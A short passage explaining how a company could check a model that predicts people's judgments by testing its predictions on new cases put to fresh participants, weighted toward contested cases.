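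A company can use a model and still avoid the circularity if it tests the model's predictions against people's answers. It could survey 1,000 people about 200 cases, train a model on their answers, and have it predict the answers to 2,000 more cases. It would then put 100 of the new cases to people who had not taken part before. These should include many cases on which people are likely to disagree, because a model can score well on average by getting the easy cases right. Where the predictions were wrong, the company would have to ask people instead.
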